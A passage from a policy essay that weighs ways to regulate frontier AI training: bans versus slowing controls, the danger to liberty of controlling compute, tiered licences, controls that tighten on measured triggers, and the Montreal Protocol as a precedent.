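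The first premise is mostly true, though governments would have to extend the tools considerably. The second leaves out competition between developers. When controls only slow developers down, the first company to get past them wins customers, so each company still has a reason to hurry. A ban that binds everyone removes that reason, because nobody can win by going faster. OpenAI made a similar point when it called for common standards so that companies that spend longer on safety don't lose out to faster rivals.

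This reply depends on developers trusting each other to comply. A company that suspects its rivals of training in secret has the same reason to hurry as before, and under a ban it also has a reason to hide its own training. A ban that developers don't expect their rivals to obey could therefore be worse than friction, because officials would lose the information that open applications provide.

The step-by-step approach still has a practical advantage. Chip records and inspections take years to set up, and a government that already has them can impose a ban faster if it later decides it needs one.

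### The danger of controlling compute

The most serious objection to prohibition is that the power needed to enforce it could do as much damage as AI. thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, sets out the argument, which can be broken into four premises:

1. Strict control of the world's compute requires severe powers over a resource that everyone uses.
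2. Whoever runs the system gains great power over everybody else.
3. Where democracy is already weakening, political leaders are more likely to use that power to make their own rule permanent.
4. A permanent dictatorship could be as bad as extinction, or worse.

If these claims are true, supporters of strict control have to show that it reduces the risk from AI by more than it increases the risk of permanent tyranny, rather than treating it as a harmless delay.

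Supporters often compare AI chips with uranium, which governments already control without oppressing anyone. thedavidsj replies that uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the power stations and ignore the people using the electricity. AI chips have many kinds of uses and users, so finding the dangerous uses means looking at what users do. The author, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical method that would identify only the dangerous uses and protect everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

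The first premise depends heavily on where the limit is set. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would cover many universities and small companies. A rule that covered only sites with 100,000 chips would affect very few owners and require no scrutiny of ordinary users. But the limit has to fall as algorithms improve, so a system that covers few owners at first may later cover more.

Lawmakers can also divide the power. MIRI's rule that American and Chinese inspectors must agree would keep either government, acting alone, from using the system to favour its own companies. National courts and published rules would also help, though they protect people least in the countries where the danger of dictatorship is greatest.

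Leaving AI unregulated could also concentrate power, if one company or government gets far ahead of the rest. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition helps prevent this. It may, but competition also makes developers reluctant to slow down. Tyranny is therefore a risk both under strict control and without regulation. thedavidsj does not estimate either risk, and offers only a personal judgement that strict control is probably more dangerous.

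Milder controls can also be abused, because they often leave more to officials' judgement. A flat limit of 10^26 FLOP applies to every company, whereas the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 applied only to Anthropic and gave no reasons. Weitzman similarly noted that in pollution policy, an agency that can adjust charges is more flexible than a legislature that sets limits, but may be more likely to give in to special interests.

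A broad system threatens everyone's privacy even when officials have little discretion, and officials with a lot of discretion can threaten companies that are out of favour even when the system is narrow. The worst combination is a broad system in which officials can grant exceptions as they like. thedavidsj accepts some export controls and customer checks, and argues that the danger grows as they become more severe. That position is a better guide than rejecting all controls on compute.

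### Licences below a limit and a ban above it

A government could regulate training runs by size, leaving small ones alone, requiring permission for larger ones and forbidding the largest. Officials would then concentrate on the middle group, and their worst possible mistake in reviewing an application would be less serious because they could not approve a run above the upper limit.

Sanders and Casar's bill has some of these features. Landes reports that the bill's pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and last until a federal review process is working. The bill's weakness is its top tier, a permanent ban that depends on a disputed definition instead of a numerical threshold.

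Ending the pause would also require officials to run the review process. If Congress passed the law but didn't fund the new AI department, reviews would never start, and the temporary pause above 10^25 operations would become a ban that nobody had voted for.

The American rule on rented chips is a working example of the lower boundary. But it sets no upper limit beyond which BIS must refuse, so decisions on the largest requests depend entirely on officials' judgement.

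### Controls that tighten on a trigger

Controls could also become stricter automatically when something measurable happens, such as a model passing a test of hacking ability. Weitzman considers instructions that change with circumstances the ideal, but he thinks they are impractical because they are expensive to write, are hard to understand, and may depend on facts that only the regulated firm knows. An AI developer usually knows more than officials about its newest model and would have a reason to make it look less capable.

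OpenAI proposed a version of this idea on 30 November 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, laboratories would agree on limits for how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

OpenAI would measure a model's ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well it predicts the next word of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the score is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal can't yet bind anyone, because OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

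The same day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a plan that relies on law. Public agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block their training or release. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. This would delay each generation by at most two or three months, and probably less, because the developer could keep working with its older models. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait.

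A trigger has to come early enough for officials to act on it, so one that depends on an actual disaster cannot prevent a catastrophe that comes without warning. If officials need six months to confirm a warning and stop a training run, a developer whose compute and algorithms together improve 15-fold a year will advance nearly fourfold in that time. To stop that developer at the equivalent of 10^27 FLOP, the trigger would have to be set at about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

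### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for a limit that became a ban. Countries signed it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in refrigerators and spray cans. The original text required rich countries to freeze production and use at 1986 levels and then halve them by the end of the 1990s. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a nearly complete ban, which took effect in 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them comply.

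The treaty's members could tighten the limits because they had agreed from the start to review them as the science developed. They also allowed exceptions where no substitute existed, such as for asthma inhalers. All members of the United Nations have ratified the treaty, and the ozone layer is projected to return to its 1980 state over much of the world by about 2040.

AI companies' attitudes partly resemble those of the CFC industry. American CFC producers came to support international limits in 1986, but in 1987 DuPont, a leading producer, still told Congress that there was no crisis serious enough for the United States to act alone. OpenAI similarly wants standards that also apply to its competitors.

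The comparison with the ozone treaty is much weaker for enforcement. Scientists can detect banned chemicals in the atmosphere even if a government hides the factory, but a secret training run leaves no such trace. Ozone loss also built up gradually from many producers' emissions, so the treaty could succeed despite some illegal trade, whereas a ban meant to prevent one developer from causing a catastrophe might fail completely after a single violation.

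Manufacturers could also replace CFCs, so people kept their refrigerators. The first substitutes were related chemicals that did less damage, and governments are now phasing those out too. A developer forbidden to train a more capable model has no harmless substitute that does the same work. Governments also had no military reason to want more CFCs than their rivals, whereas the United States and China both regard advanced AI as a source of national power.
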